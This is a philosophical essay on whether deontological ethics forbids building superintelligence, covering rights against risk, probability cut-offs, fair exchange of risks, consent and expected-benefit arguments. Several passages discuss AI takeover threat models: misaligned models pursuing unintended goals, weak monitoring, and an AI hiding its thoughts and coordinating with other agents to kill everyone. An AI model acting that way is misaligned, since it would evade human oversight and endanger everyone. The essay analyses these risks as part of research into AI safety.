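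Nozick thought that defenders of rights could not easily claim that only risks above a certain probability violate rights. In their tradition, even stealing a penny violates the owner's rights. If they set no minimum for harm, it is unclear how they could justify one for probability. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, agrees that any such limit would have to come from outside the theory of rights, although regulators do use figures like one in a million.

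A limit also has strange implications. Suppose we set it at one in 500,000. The man now picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, before he aims at the sleeper. Her chance of dying is one in 600,000, which is under the limit, but Smith points out that a bystander could still use force to stop him. Smith also discusses David McCarthy's example of a man who wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, the one neighbour who shares the pond has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. If these chances are independent, the probability that the river harms at least one person is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. Yet if the limit lies between one in a thousand and one in a million, only dumping in the pond infringes anybody's rights.

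Extinction differs from the river in that its victims would all die together. If each of eight billion people has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, the chance that anyone dies in it is also one in a million. A larger population would mean more deaths if the catastrophe happened, but wouldn't make it more likely.

Another response allows people to impose risks as long as they compensate those they injure. Nozick objected that some injuries are beyond compensation, and that a general permission to injure and pay would frighten many people who are never injured and so never compensated. Sune Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) finds significant practical problems with both limits and compensation duties. Compensation after extinction is impossible. A company could pay people beforehand for bearing the risk, but that would be closer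 to buying their consent than to compensating them for a loss.

McCarthy keeps the right against all risks but denies that it is absolute. Someone who suddenly falls ill may take a drug from a stranger's stockpile to save his own life, even though this infringes the stranger's property rights. Likewise, making toast infringes the neighbour's right but is permissible. Smith thinks this trivialises rights, because a taste for toast is not the kind of thing that should outweigh one. Maheshwari and Nyholm face much the same difficulty. They suggest that throwing a frisbee in a park may involve slight domination, which the benefits of the game outweigh.

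McCarthy, developing a suggestion of Thomson's, argues that low-risk roulette is so much worse than making toast because the roulette player intends to endanger the sleeper and the man making toast doesn't. Smith replies with a case in which the toaster is broken and a third party offers the man a slice of toast if he fires one of the 100,000 revolvers at the sleeper. The man has no wish to endanger her, but he is hardly better than someone who plays for fun. AI developers don't intend to put anyone at risk either, but if Smith is right, their good intentions do little to justify the risks they impose.

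Smith's own proposal is that we have a right against acts that could harm us in a way that would need no special explanation, however improbable the harm. If the revolver killed the sleeper, no special explanation would be needed, since the bullet had to be in some chamber. If the toaster killed the neighbour, we would look for faulty wiring, a gas leak or a reason why nobody raised the alarm. If Häggström is right that a superintelligent machine will tend to acquire goals of its own unless its makers prevent it, then disaster would need no more explanation than the sleeper's death. If disaster could happen only after several reliable safeguards had failed, AI would be more like the toaster.

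The proposal has a drawback, which Smith accepts. If a high fence and penalties for trespassing keep people away from the river, any injury would need a special explanation, so dumping the chemical there might infringe nobody's rights, even if the chance that it harms someone is still above 60 per cent. That is hard to believe, and an AI company could exploit the proposal by adding safeguards that make disaster look abnormal without making it unlikely. Safeguards often fail together. *Risk* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a factory hall with three safety valves, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. The chance that all three fail could be higher than one in a billion, because a single fire could destroy them all. A machine clever enough to defeat one safeguard might defeat the others in the same way. Smith notes that one could accept a right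 against probable harms alongside the right he proposes, and for AI we would surely need both.

### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Hansson grants everyone a prima facie right not to be put at risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. He then asks what could override it. He first considers the usual rule in risk analysis, that a risk is acceptable if the total expected benefits exceed the total expected harms. He rejects this rule because it ignores who gets the benefits and who bears the risks. For example, a polluting factory may enrich a whole country while the people living near the factory bear all the danger to health.

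Hansson also imagines a gas leak in a chemical plant. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will then have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 people nearby to a 0.1 per cent chance of death each. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means ten, but Hansson thinks that a rational manager may refuse to send him. The best argument for minimising expected deaths is that doing so reduces actual deaths over many decisions. A seat-belt law that lowers the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 to 300 a year really will save about a hundred people annually. But no run of other decisions could average out a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life, and the same must be true of an AI that kills everyone.

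Hansson lets people trade risks, because allowing a risk only when it brought a greater benefit to the person exposed would stop all traffic. Most of the cars that endanger a pedestrian in Stockholm are of no use to her, but she puts up with other people's driving and they put up with hers. The risks traded can be of different kinds. She may live near a factory whose product she never buys, while people near a distant factory bear a risk from the making of something she uses every day.

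This suggests that we may expose someone to a risk if she benefits overall from the social system of traded risks to which it belongs. But a society could meet this condition while protecting one class and sending another to do all the dangerous work, as long as the workers were slightly better off than they would be outside society. Hansson adds that the system must be equitable, so that everyone who bears the risks gets a fair share of the advantages. Someone who wants to expose a person to a risk then has to justify exposing that particular person, and can't merely show that the total benefits outweigh the total risks.

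Maheshwari and Nyholm would add the condition that the system must not involve domination. This seems right, because an arrangement could be fair and benefit everyone and still leave one party free to change the risks whenever it liked.

It is also unclear what counts as the system. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant is much better off than her ancestors if the system is modern industry as a whole, but she may well be worse off if it is only the plant and its customers. The more widely we define the system, the more easily good risks can mask a bad one. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and says it must be specified further before anyone can apply it.

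The test gives a mixed but mostly unfavourable result for superintelligence. Everyone bears the risk, including small children and people who have never used a computer. Investors and employees stand to gain first, and probably most, though new medicines and cheaper goods might eventually reach nearly everybody. Developers would die in a catastrophe along with the rest of us, but the risk is not mutual in the way that traffic risk is, because a farmer in Malawi doesn't expose anyone at OpenAI to a comparable danger. A captain who steers through a minefield to save time has a reason to be careful because he shares the danger with his passengers, but his sharing it doesn't compensate them.

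Whether the farmer gains on balance depends on the alternative. If superintelligence would otherwise never be built, a small enough risk might be worth it for him, provided he got his share of the benefits. If it would otherwise be built some years later and more safely, taking the risk now looks much worse, and Carlsmith thinks even selfish people would do better to wait. Hansson doesn't say which comparison to use. But when a safer version of the project is available, a developer can hardly justify the dangerous version by pointing out that it is better than no project.

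The test gives a clearer result on fairness. No existing arrangement guarantees the farmer a share of what AI companies earn, and he has no control over their decisions. A global fund could guarantee him a share, but it wouldn't make him any safer. As things stand, building superintelligence seems to fail Hansson's test, though software that helps doctors read X-rays could easily pass. Neither result depends on what happens centuries from now, because the test compares risks and advantages for the people exposed.

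### Can a deontologist drive to work?

Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that deontologists can't oppose AI risk without hypocrisy. He says that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can, only makes deaths possible, as do many everyday activities. A driver may run somebody over, someone having a conversation may pass on the flu, and a person playing outside might catch a disease that goes on to wipe out humanity. If the deontologist answers that everyday risks are much smaller, Decker replies that anyone who argues about which numbers to believe has "acceded to consequentialism". He would develop AGI even at a substantial risk of extinction rather than stop AI entirely, partly because everyone now alive will otherwise die anyway.

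Decker is right that the bare possibility of killing someone isn't enough to make an act wrong, and Nozick's problem shows how hard it is for believers in rights to say which possibilities are. But a constraint can depend on the size of a risk without becoming a consequentialist rule to minimise expected deaths. Suppose a woman would break a promise to meet a friend for lunch only if a child's life depended on it. She is considering how much is at stake, but that doesn't commit her to breaking promises whenever the total benefit is slightly higher. Hansson's test also uses estimates of risk and benefit, but it applies them to one person at a time, so it can forbid an act even when its total benefits far outweigh its total risks.

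If people like Häggström are even roughly right, the risk from AI is far larger than the risk a driver imposes on others. Suppose a drive to work has a one in ten million chance of killing somebody. A 10 per cent chance of extinction is a million times greater, and each person alive faces all of it, while the driver's risk is divided among everyone along the route.

Driving is also reciprocal. Other motorists expose a commuter to about as much danger as she exposes them to, and all of them get to travel. Reciprocity alone wouldn't make the risk acceptable. Maheshwari and Nyholm note that two drunk drivers on the same road each risk the other's life, and neither has treated the other acceptably. Ordinary driving is different because people gain from the exchange and because licences, speed limits and the police keep the danger low. A sober driver can condemn drunk drivers without hypocrisy,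 and she can condemn an AI company on similar grounds.

Decker's charge would succeed, however, if AI were about as likely to wipe out humanity as a child playing in the park is. A deontologist who accepted the risk from the child would then need some other reason to reject the risk from AI. She therefore has to ask how dangerous AI is, and she can't settle that just by pointing out that extinction is possible.

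## Which forecasts the argument still needs

A deontologist who opposes building superintelligence has to estimate how likely it is to kill people who are alive now. This forecast is hard, but cluelessness about the long run doesn't undermine it. To estimate whether a machine built in 2030 will kill a woman who is now forty, we can ignore everything that happens after about 2090. Engineers can also gather evidence along the way by testing and observing today's models.

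The argument still needs the probability that somebody builds superintelligence within the lifetime of people now alive, the probability that it then kills them, and some idea of how much a particular company adds to the danger. If five companies are racing and the total danger is 10 per cent, it doesn't follow that each imposes a risk of 10 per cent.

We also need to know which probabilities count. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, considers the probabilities the agent actually believes, the ones her evidence supports, and the ones she would have reached with more research. He favours those she would have after doing as much research as morality requires, though he admits that this might be circular. If only the beliefs of the people running an AI company counted, sincere optimists who had never looked into the danger could risk everyone's life without doing anything wrong.

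### Two skiers and one bullet

A fixed cut-off is the simplest way to fit probability into a constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a rule that permits an act only if its chance of killing an innocent person is below 0.1 per cent. The act's benefits, however large, may count in its favour only if the risk is below that figure.

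*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) explains why believers in absolute constraints need something like a probability cut-off. A constraint that forbids any chance of a violation would, like a right against every risk, rule out almost every act, since almost any act might break a promise the agent has forgotten. A constraint that forbids only acts certain to violate it would never apply, because we are never quite certain of anything. A cut-off between the two avoids both results. Choosing 0.1 per cent over 0.2 is arbitrary, but so is the exact number chosen for a speed limit, and speed limits are still workable.

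Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006) raise a more serious problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. He believes it is permissible to kill someone who is attempting murder but always wrong to kill someone who endangers others unknowingly, and he can't be sure which either skier is doing.

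Suppose the cut-off is 10 per cent and each skier has a 6 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The marksman may then shoot either skier alone, but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6 per cent. If morality judges each shot separately, he may kill both with two bullets, but he may not kill both with one, because that single shot carries the whole 11.6 per cent risk. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets makes any moral difference.

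AI companies could run into the same problem. Suppose the limit on the risk of killing everyone is 2 per cent, and two companies each release a model with a risk of 1.5 per cent. Each release is within the limit, but if the risks are independent, the two together carry a risk of about 3 per cent. If the companies merged and launched both models as one product, they would exceed the limit without making anyone less safe.

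Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answer that the cut-off should apply to the risk each possible victim faces, not to the total risk the agent imposes. Neither skier faces more than a 6 per cent chance of being wrongly killed, so the marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the difficulty returns when several acts endanger the same person. Every AI release endangers the same eight billion people, so a limit that protects each person has to cover all the releases she is exposed to, including those by different companies.

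### Thirty-five releases

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working on safety at OpenAI when he wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2 per cent.

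This is one total risk in return for one enormous reward. Häggström warns against treating it as a limit on each new model. If 2 per cent is acceptable for GPT-5, it would seem acceptable for GPT-6 too, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Humanity's chance of surviving n such releases is 0.98^n, which first falls below one half after 35 releases, when it is about 0.49. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2 per cent, each release could add only about 0.06 per cent, or one in 1,700.

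The calculation assumes that each release brings a 2 per cent risk to whoever has survived the earlier ones. But the risks may be closely related. If the main danger is that current training methods produce machines with hostile goals, surviving ten releases is some evidence that the methods don't do this, and the eleventh is less worrying. Releasing thirty-five nearly identical models would be little more dangerous than releasing one, though releasing a series of increasingly capable models could be much more dangerous.

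Limiting the total risk solves the arithmetical problem, but somebody then has to divide the total among companies. If the first few use up 1.9 of the 2 per cent, a newcomer can do hardly anything, even if it is the most careful. To tell whether it may release a model, a company following this rule must know what its rivals have done and will do.

Companies could still resist adding up the releases by arguing that each one is a separate decision. Lazar has argued that whether we should judge acts singly or as a campaign can depend on whether each is a necessary part of a series that is justified as a whole. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders explicitly set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, and the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic followed partly because they distrusted the existing companies. Lazar's test seems to favour adding up the releases here, because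 a company that defends each model as a step towards a great goal can't also ask us to ignore where the series leads.

### Cut-offs that fall as the stakes rise

A fixed cut-off also ignores how many people would die. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion of us means 8,000 expected deaths, as Häggström calculated, but each person's risk is only about what a motorist accepts on a drive of a few hundred miles. A constraint with a cut-off of 0.1 per cent would not prohibit imposing that risk.

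We could lower the limit on the probability of harm as the harm grows. If the limit for killing one person is one in a thousand and we divide it by the number of possible victims, the limit for killing everyone is one in eight trillion. That seems far too strict. It might even forbid ordinary journeys, since, as Häggström recalls, a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. If we divide by the square root of the number of victims instead, the limit is about one in 89 million, which sounds more sensible, but the idea of a constraint gives us no reason to use the square root.

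It is also unclear why the number of victims should matter to someone who cares about how each person is treated. The forty-year-old woman loses her life whether she dies alone or with everyone else. She loses more in an extinction, because her children die too and nobody carries on anything she worked for. Those extra losses are a reason for a stricter limit on risk, but hardly for one eight billion times stricter.

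*In dubious battle* (Lazar 2018) abandons cut-offs for the ethics of killing and argues that deontologists should adapt decision theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar says they need only two claims from it. The first is that we can rank the possible outcomes of an act by how strongly our reasons support the act in each case. The second is that each of these reasons should count in proportion to its probability.

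Descriptions of outcomes can include moral facts. The outcome "eight billion people die" could result from an asteroid, but the outcome "the company kills eight billion people" gives the company a special reason not to act. Because this reason is agent-relative, the theory can include constraints. The ranking of outcomes can also depend on how recklessly an agent behaves. Lazar thinks a soldier who kills an innocent person does something worse if, when she fired, her victim was more likely to be innocent.

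Suppose we count killing a person as 1,000 times worse than letting one die, and a company believes that its machine will either kill everyone alive or save them all from an early death. If p is the chance that it kills them, the case against building it has a weight of 1,000 × p × 8 billion, and the case for building it has a weight of (1 − p) × 8 billion. The case against is stronger when p is above about 0.1 per cent. If killing is only ten times worse than letting die, the threshold is about 9 per cent. The calculation leaves out that the people the company hopes to save are the same people it endangers, which may weaken the constraint.

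Lazar's approach handles the skiers well, because two shots carry twice the expected wrong of one and the number of bullets makes no difference. He has another argument against ignoring small probabilities. Suppose a company may ignore any possibility with a probability below 1 per cent, and its machine has a 6 per cent chance of killing everyone. The company could divide that danger into ten scenarios, such as the machine releasing a virus or taking over weapons, each with a probability of 0.6 per cent, and then ignore them all. If we instead multiply the wrong in each scenario by its probability and add up the results, the total is the same however the company divides the danger.

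Adding up every reason for and against an act, however, has a serious drawback for someone who distrusts long-run forecasts. The good of people in the year 3000 is presumably one of those reasons, so we would again have to guess about it. A cut-off avoids this problem because a company above it can't defend itself by pointing to benefits, even those it promises for the year 3000.

One solution is to cap the weight given to good consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 units, while killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. A more than 10 per cent risk of killing someone is then always wrong, because no amount of good can outweigh it. A smaller risk can be acceptable if enough good comes of it. But if each victim adds another 1,000 units of loss, even a one-in-80-billion chance of killing everyone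 is too much. Someone who accepts that result has to explain why deaths should keep adding up when the company causes them but not when it prevents them.

A deontologist could instead keep Lazar's method but count only reasons that concern people now alive, because those are the people the company owes a justification. This keeps the far future out of the calculation. She would still have to decide how much weight to give each reason, but if the probability of disaster is 10 per cent or more, she may not need to be precise.

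### Today's models and the next ones

Is it that high? Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the models the company had by July. One of the dangers it covers is misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning that a model pursues goals its makers didn't intend where it could do great damage. The company had raised its rating of this danger from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

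METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

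The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR had much more access for a second review in November, which covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

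These reviews are good evidence that the models of July 2026 were unlikely to kill everyone. They are much weaker evidence about later models, because they rely on limits in capability that AI companies are working to overcome. A company therefore can't justify building more capable models by showing that its current ones are too weak to do such harm. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own assessment that dangerous capabilities could change suddenly as models get larger.

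Calling the risk "low" also leaves its probability unspecified. If "low" meant one in ten thousand, the expected deaths from a single model would still be 800,000, so someone with a strict limit on risk would want to know whether it meant that or one in a billion.

Estimates for the coming years are much higher. Hubinger's is more than 10 per cent within a decade, which Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also reported. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), he judges current models to be low-risk, so he agrees with METR about the present. Spread evenly, 10 per cent over a decade is about 1 per cent a year, several times the chance that a healthy forty-year-old in a rich country dies of anything else.

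Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote in TIME that there is about a 50 per cent chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI, though he doesn't claim to be precise (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). According to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), he thinks an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AI agents. Companies deliberately train models in skills very close to these. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

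Sceptics such as Newport and Franzen don't expect AI to wipe us out. Others are unsure, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who agreed to advise a new institute for AI safety partly because he didn't know how worried he should be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he adds that cutting the risk by even 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation.

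These figures are all personal judgments, because nobody has built a superintelligence whose effects could be measured. The people who give them also aren't a random sample. Researchers who fear extinction are more likely to work on preventing it, while those who think the danger is negligible have little reason to study it. AI companies, on the other hand, give their staff incentives to be optimistic.

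Still, someone who mostly sides with the sceptics can end up with a worrying figure. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they are right and the danger is practically nil, and a 20 per cent chance that Hubinger is right and it is 10 per cent. Her estimate should then be 2 per cent, which is Aaronson's limit. If she takes Irving's 50 per cent as the alternative, she reaches the same figure by giving him only a 4 per cent chance of being right. She shouldn't give even that much credence to everyone who announces a frightening number without examining their reasons and the sceptics'. But to stay below that limit, she has to be very confident that the worried people are wrong, and it isn't obvious what would justify such confidence about a machine that nobody has built yet.

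### Doing without a probability

Some people would prefer not to rely on such figures at all. In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a rule for potential catastrophes, based on John Rawls's discussion of when it is rational to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule applies only when we have no reliable probabilities, we care little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures, and the other options could end in something we can't accept.

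Superintelligence seems to meet the first condition, because extinction is about as unacceptable as an outcome can be. The second condition, that people care little about the benefits they would give up, is more doubtful. A healthy woman of forty may not mind waiting a few more years for cheaper goods or better software, but a man dying of cancer may want a cure more than almost anything else. The rule also doesn't settle what to do if the cautious option could end in the same disaster. If a careless rival would build superintelligence anyway, everyone may die whether or not a careful company stops.

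Gardiner's rule also requires some estimate of probability. He applies it only to realistic threats, since otherwise we would have to guard against every imaginable disaster. To decide whether a threat is realistic, we need at least a rough idea of how likely it is. That is easier than choosing between 2 and 10 per cent, but Newport and Irving disagree on exactly this point.

Another approach is to place the burden of proof on developers. Klotz (2026) does this in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, as Häggström does, and interprets the precautionary principle as a rule about that burden, not as a ban. His own reason for caution is the unusual argument that general intelligence has a poor record of helping species survive, since horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years without it and humans, after about 300,000, already threaten themselves with extinction. This is weak evidence about machines,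 but his point about the burden of proof doesn't depend on it. We already expect an aircraft maker to show that a new design is safe, and a regulator can keep it on the ground without proof that it will crash.

Who bears the burden of proof can change the outcome. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's July models posed little risk, so the company could go ahead if critics had to prove the danger. But Jurkovic and colleagues also found that the company's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, so Anthropic would have failed if it had to prove that its models were aligned.

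The aircraft maker also knows how safe its design has to be, because regulators set a standard. Without a standard, "show that the risk is small" could mean almost anything, and to set one for AI we would again need to say what probability of killing everyone is acceptable. The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, but not how much risk is too much. Placing that burden on developers could also amount to a ban in practice, because if Häggström is right about the limits of testing, no developer could meet a demanding standard by tests alone.

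The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a more general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Both acting and not acting carry serious risks, so a principle that forbids us to take any serious risk forbids both. Aaronson gives a fitting example. Campaigners in the 1970s and 1980s fought nuclear power because they feared meltdowns and radioactive waste. He argues that they made reactors slow and expensive to build, which forced the world to burn more fossil fuels and so helped to cause climate change. He adds that they may have saved civilisation after all, if global warming is the only thing preventing another ice age. Someone who applied precaution to AI could likewise cause one harm while trying to prevent another.

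Sunstein's objection works well against a principle that tells us to avoid all serious risks, but less well against Gardiner's, which applies only to catastrophes and only under certain conditions. Sunstein himself accepts a limited principle for catastrophic risks whose probability we don't know. Deontologists can also answer that the risks on the two sides differ morally. A company that builds a lethal machine kills people, whereas a company that doesn't build it at most allows them to die of diseases that the machine might have cured. The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing can therefore require a developer to stop even though stopping is also dangerous. This answer does less to justify a government in forcing the developer to stop, because preventing someone from delivering a cure looks more like doing harm than failing to invent one does.

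## Consent, and whether expected benefit can replace it

A surgeon does nothing wrong by opening the chest of a patient who has agreed to the operation, but commits a serious crime if the patient has refused. Likewise, if everyone old enough to consent agreed to let AI companies risk building superintelligence, the companies would wrong none of those people by going ahead. The companies have no such agreement, so their defenders need a substitute, such as a majority vote or an argument that people would agree if they thought clearly about their own interests.

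### Eight billion vetoes

Medicine sets the strictest standard for consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* says that during the twentieth century the assumption that "doctor knows best" gave way to the view that patients should be in charge of their own care. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to cruel Nazi experiments, calls the voluntary consent of a research subject "absolutely essential". A competent patient may refuse an operation even if she will probably die without it.

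Hansson doubts that this standard can work for engineering projects, which affect whole populations at once. If each person affected has a veto, hardly any large project can go ahead, because somebody will always object. If they don't, the arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", and Hansson thinks we shouldn't call it informed consent. Häggström accepts this dilemma and adds that universal vetoes would have halted the technological progress that made the world richer. Hansson also objects that a company often can't say exactly whom its project will affect, and that asking for consent invites people to accept or reject a finished proposal when they should have a say in the alternatives.

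Identifying the people affected is easy with superintelligence, since it endangers everyone. The worry that people could only accept or reject a finished proposal is more serious. A vote for or against building superintelligence by 2030 would leave out the options of building it in 2050 or of building only narrow systems for medical research.

An individual veto sounds absurd for railways, which do most bystanders little harm, but less so for a project with a 10 per cent chance of killing each person. We already let individuals refuse to take part in medical experiments, however many lives the results might save. Those experiments can continue with other people, but nobody can exempt one person from the risk of extinction, so a single contrarian among eight billion could deny everyone else a cure for cancer. Häggström wants to stop the companies, but even he thinks that asking for literally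 everyone's consent is "a bit much".

The closest precedent he finds is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong distinguishes explicit, implied and hypothetical consent, and finds problems with each. Explicit consent is practically impossible to collect from everyone, and people who don't exist yet can't give it at all. Scientists don't know enough about the effects to inform anyone properly, and it is hard to call consent voluntary when those who refuse can't opt out. These problems apply in full to AI, except that the one about people who don't exist yet matters less, because the case against AI developers rests on the complaints of people now alive.

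Implied consent is easier to obtain. Its proponents infer which risks people accept from what they already do, such as driving, flying or taking dangerous jobs for higher pay. Wong objects that this requires an objective measure on which very different technologies carry similar risks. It also assumes that people hold the same values elsewhere as they act on in a market, and that these values don't change. Anyone who claimed to know the right measure could then declare, without asking the public, that it had agreed.

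An AI company can't show that people consent to the risks it imposes just by pointing out that they use its products. A woman who asks a chatbot to improve a letter has agreed, at most, to the risks of using that chatbot. She hasn't agreed to let the company build something far more powerful with the money it earns, and many of the people the company endangers have never used its products.

### What a majority can authorise

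Häggström concludes that the medical notion of consent doesn't suit projects on this scale, but that AI companies still need the collective consent of the population. The danger of extinction is only one of his reasons. Even if the companies' plans succeed, he expects them to wreak havoc in the labour market and transform every part of society, and he thinks it unjust to do this to people who haven't agreed. He would like to see elections in which campaigns centre on AI risk and voters are well informed about it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he says that companies should obtain the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

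No institution can hold that vote. An American election couldn't authorise anyone to endanger a farmer in Malawi, since Americans make up only about 4 per cent of the people at risk. In a global vote that counted every person equally, a majority could come entirely from Asia, while counting countries equally could let tiny states outvote India. Wong reports a proposal by David Morrow and colleagues that decisions about geoengineering are legitimate if they are made by legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect people's moral rights. No such institutions exist for the whole world. The United Nations comes closest, but its members are governments, many of them unelected.

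Even a perfectly organised world vote would leave a problem for anyone who believes in constraints. If 60 villagers out of 100 agree to let a factory expose the whole village to a 10 per cent risk of death, the other 40 still haven't agreed to that risk. When a right protects each person, her neighbours usually can't give it up for her. We let majorities decide about speed limits and power stations, but those risks are small and most people gain from the whole system of rules. A vote would answer the complaint about domination, but it wouldn't answer someone who voted no and mainly fears dying.

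More than a quarter of humanity is also too young to vote. Parents can consent to a dangerous operation on a child, but only if the operation is good for her.

Voters would also have to know what they were agreeing to, but serious people's estimates of the danger range from almost zero to Irving's 50 per cent. This uncertainty needn't rule out consent, since volunteers in early drug trials can agree to risks that nobody can yet measure if the researchers are frank about their ignorance. But AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence, and a voter who had read only the public version of Anthropic's risk report would have missed the examples that worried METR.

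There has been no vote, but the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In a fuller analysis of the results, the institute (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven.

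The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until the technology is reliably safe and controllable and has public support (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition on superintelligence*), so it isn't a neutral pollster. The sample is large enough that chance alone would rarely shift the results by more than about two percentage points, but the wording is a bigger worry. "Until safety is proven" makes a pause sound temporary and its condition modest, though nobody may ever be able to prove that a superintelligence is safe. Respondents might have been less supportive if they had first read that a pause could delay cures. In 2023, support among Americans for pausing some kinds of AI research ranged from 51 to 61 per cent across differently worded questions.

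A poll of Americans can't show what Indians or Nigerians want. But the companies are the ones who need consent, and it would be very odd to read these results as giving it. Most respondents also expected somebody to develop superhuman AI whatever they thought of it, but expecting something isn't the same as consenting to it.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

A developer might reply that people would agree if they understood what they stood to gain. This is an appeal to hypothetical consent, which a developer can claim without asking anyone. Bostrom (2026) provides the best support for this reply in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, though he doesn't present his argument as one about consent. If launching superintelligence improves each person's prospects, a developer could say that each person has good reason to accept the risk.

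Bostrom is better known for stressing the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Here he asks only what would be best for people who already exist, so his argument concerns the same people as the case against AI developers.

Bostrom thinks the comparison with Russian roulette is misleading, because someone who leaves the revolver alone is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He prefers to compare humanity with a patient who has advanced heart disease. Without a bypass, she can expect to live several more months. The operation may kill her, but if it succeeds, she gains many years in better health. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence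 could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful vigour.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he estimates that the average person has roughly 40 years left without superintelligence. He supposes that with it, everyone's annual risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that constant rate, a person could expect to live about another 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

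Suppose people can expect to live another 40 years without the launch, or 1,400 years if they survive it. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy whenever x is below 98.6 per cent.

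The result depends heavily on how much success would add. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, perhaps because ageing turns out to be hard to cure. Someone with 40 years left would then break even at a risk of one in three. The same formula gives very different answers for people of different ages:

| Years left without superintelligence | Break-even risk if success gives 1,400 years | Break-even risk if success adds 20 years |
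|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95.7% | 25% |
| 40 | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 99.4% | 71.4% |

A young woman with 60 years left to live and an old man with eight could disagree about a 50 per cent risk even if both were completely selfish and agreed on all the facts.

Doubting that superintelligence will cure ageing doesn't lower the higher figures much. Suppose a successful launch has only a one in ten chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise adds nothing. The average person's life expectancy after a successful launch is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years, and the break-even risk is still about 77 per cent.

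It matters more whether people value a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom admits that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die on the spot, so he tries versions in which extra years count for less. In one version, people discount future years at 3 per cent annually, and the break-even risk in the simple model falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent because most of the 1,400 years are so far off that they hardly count.

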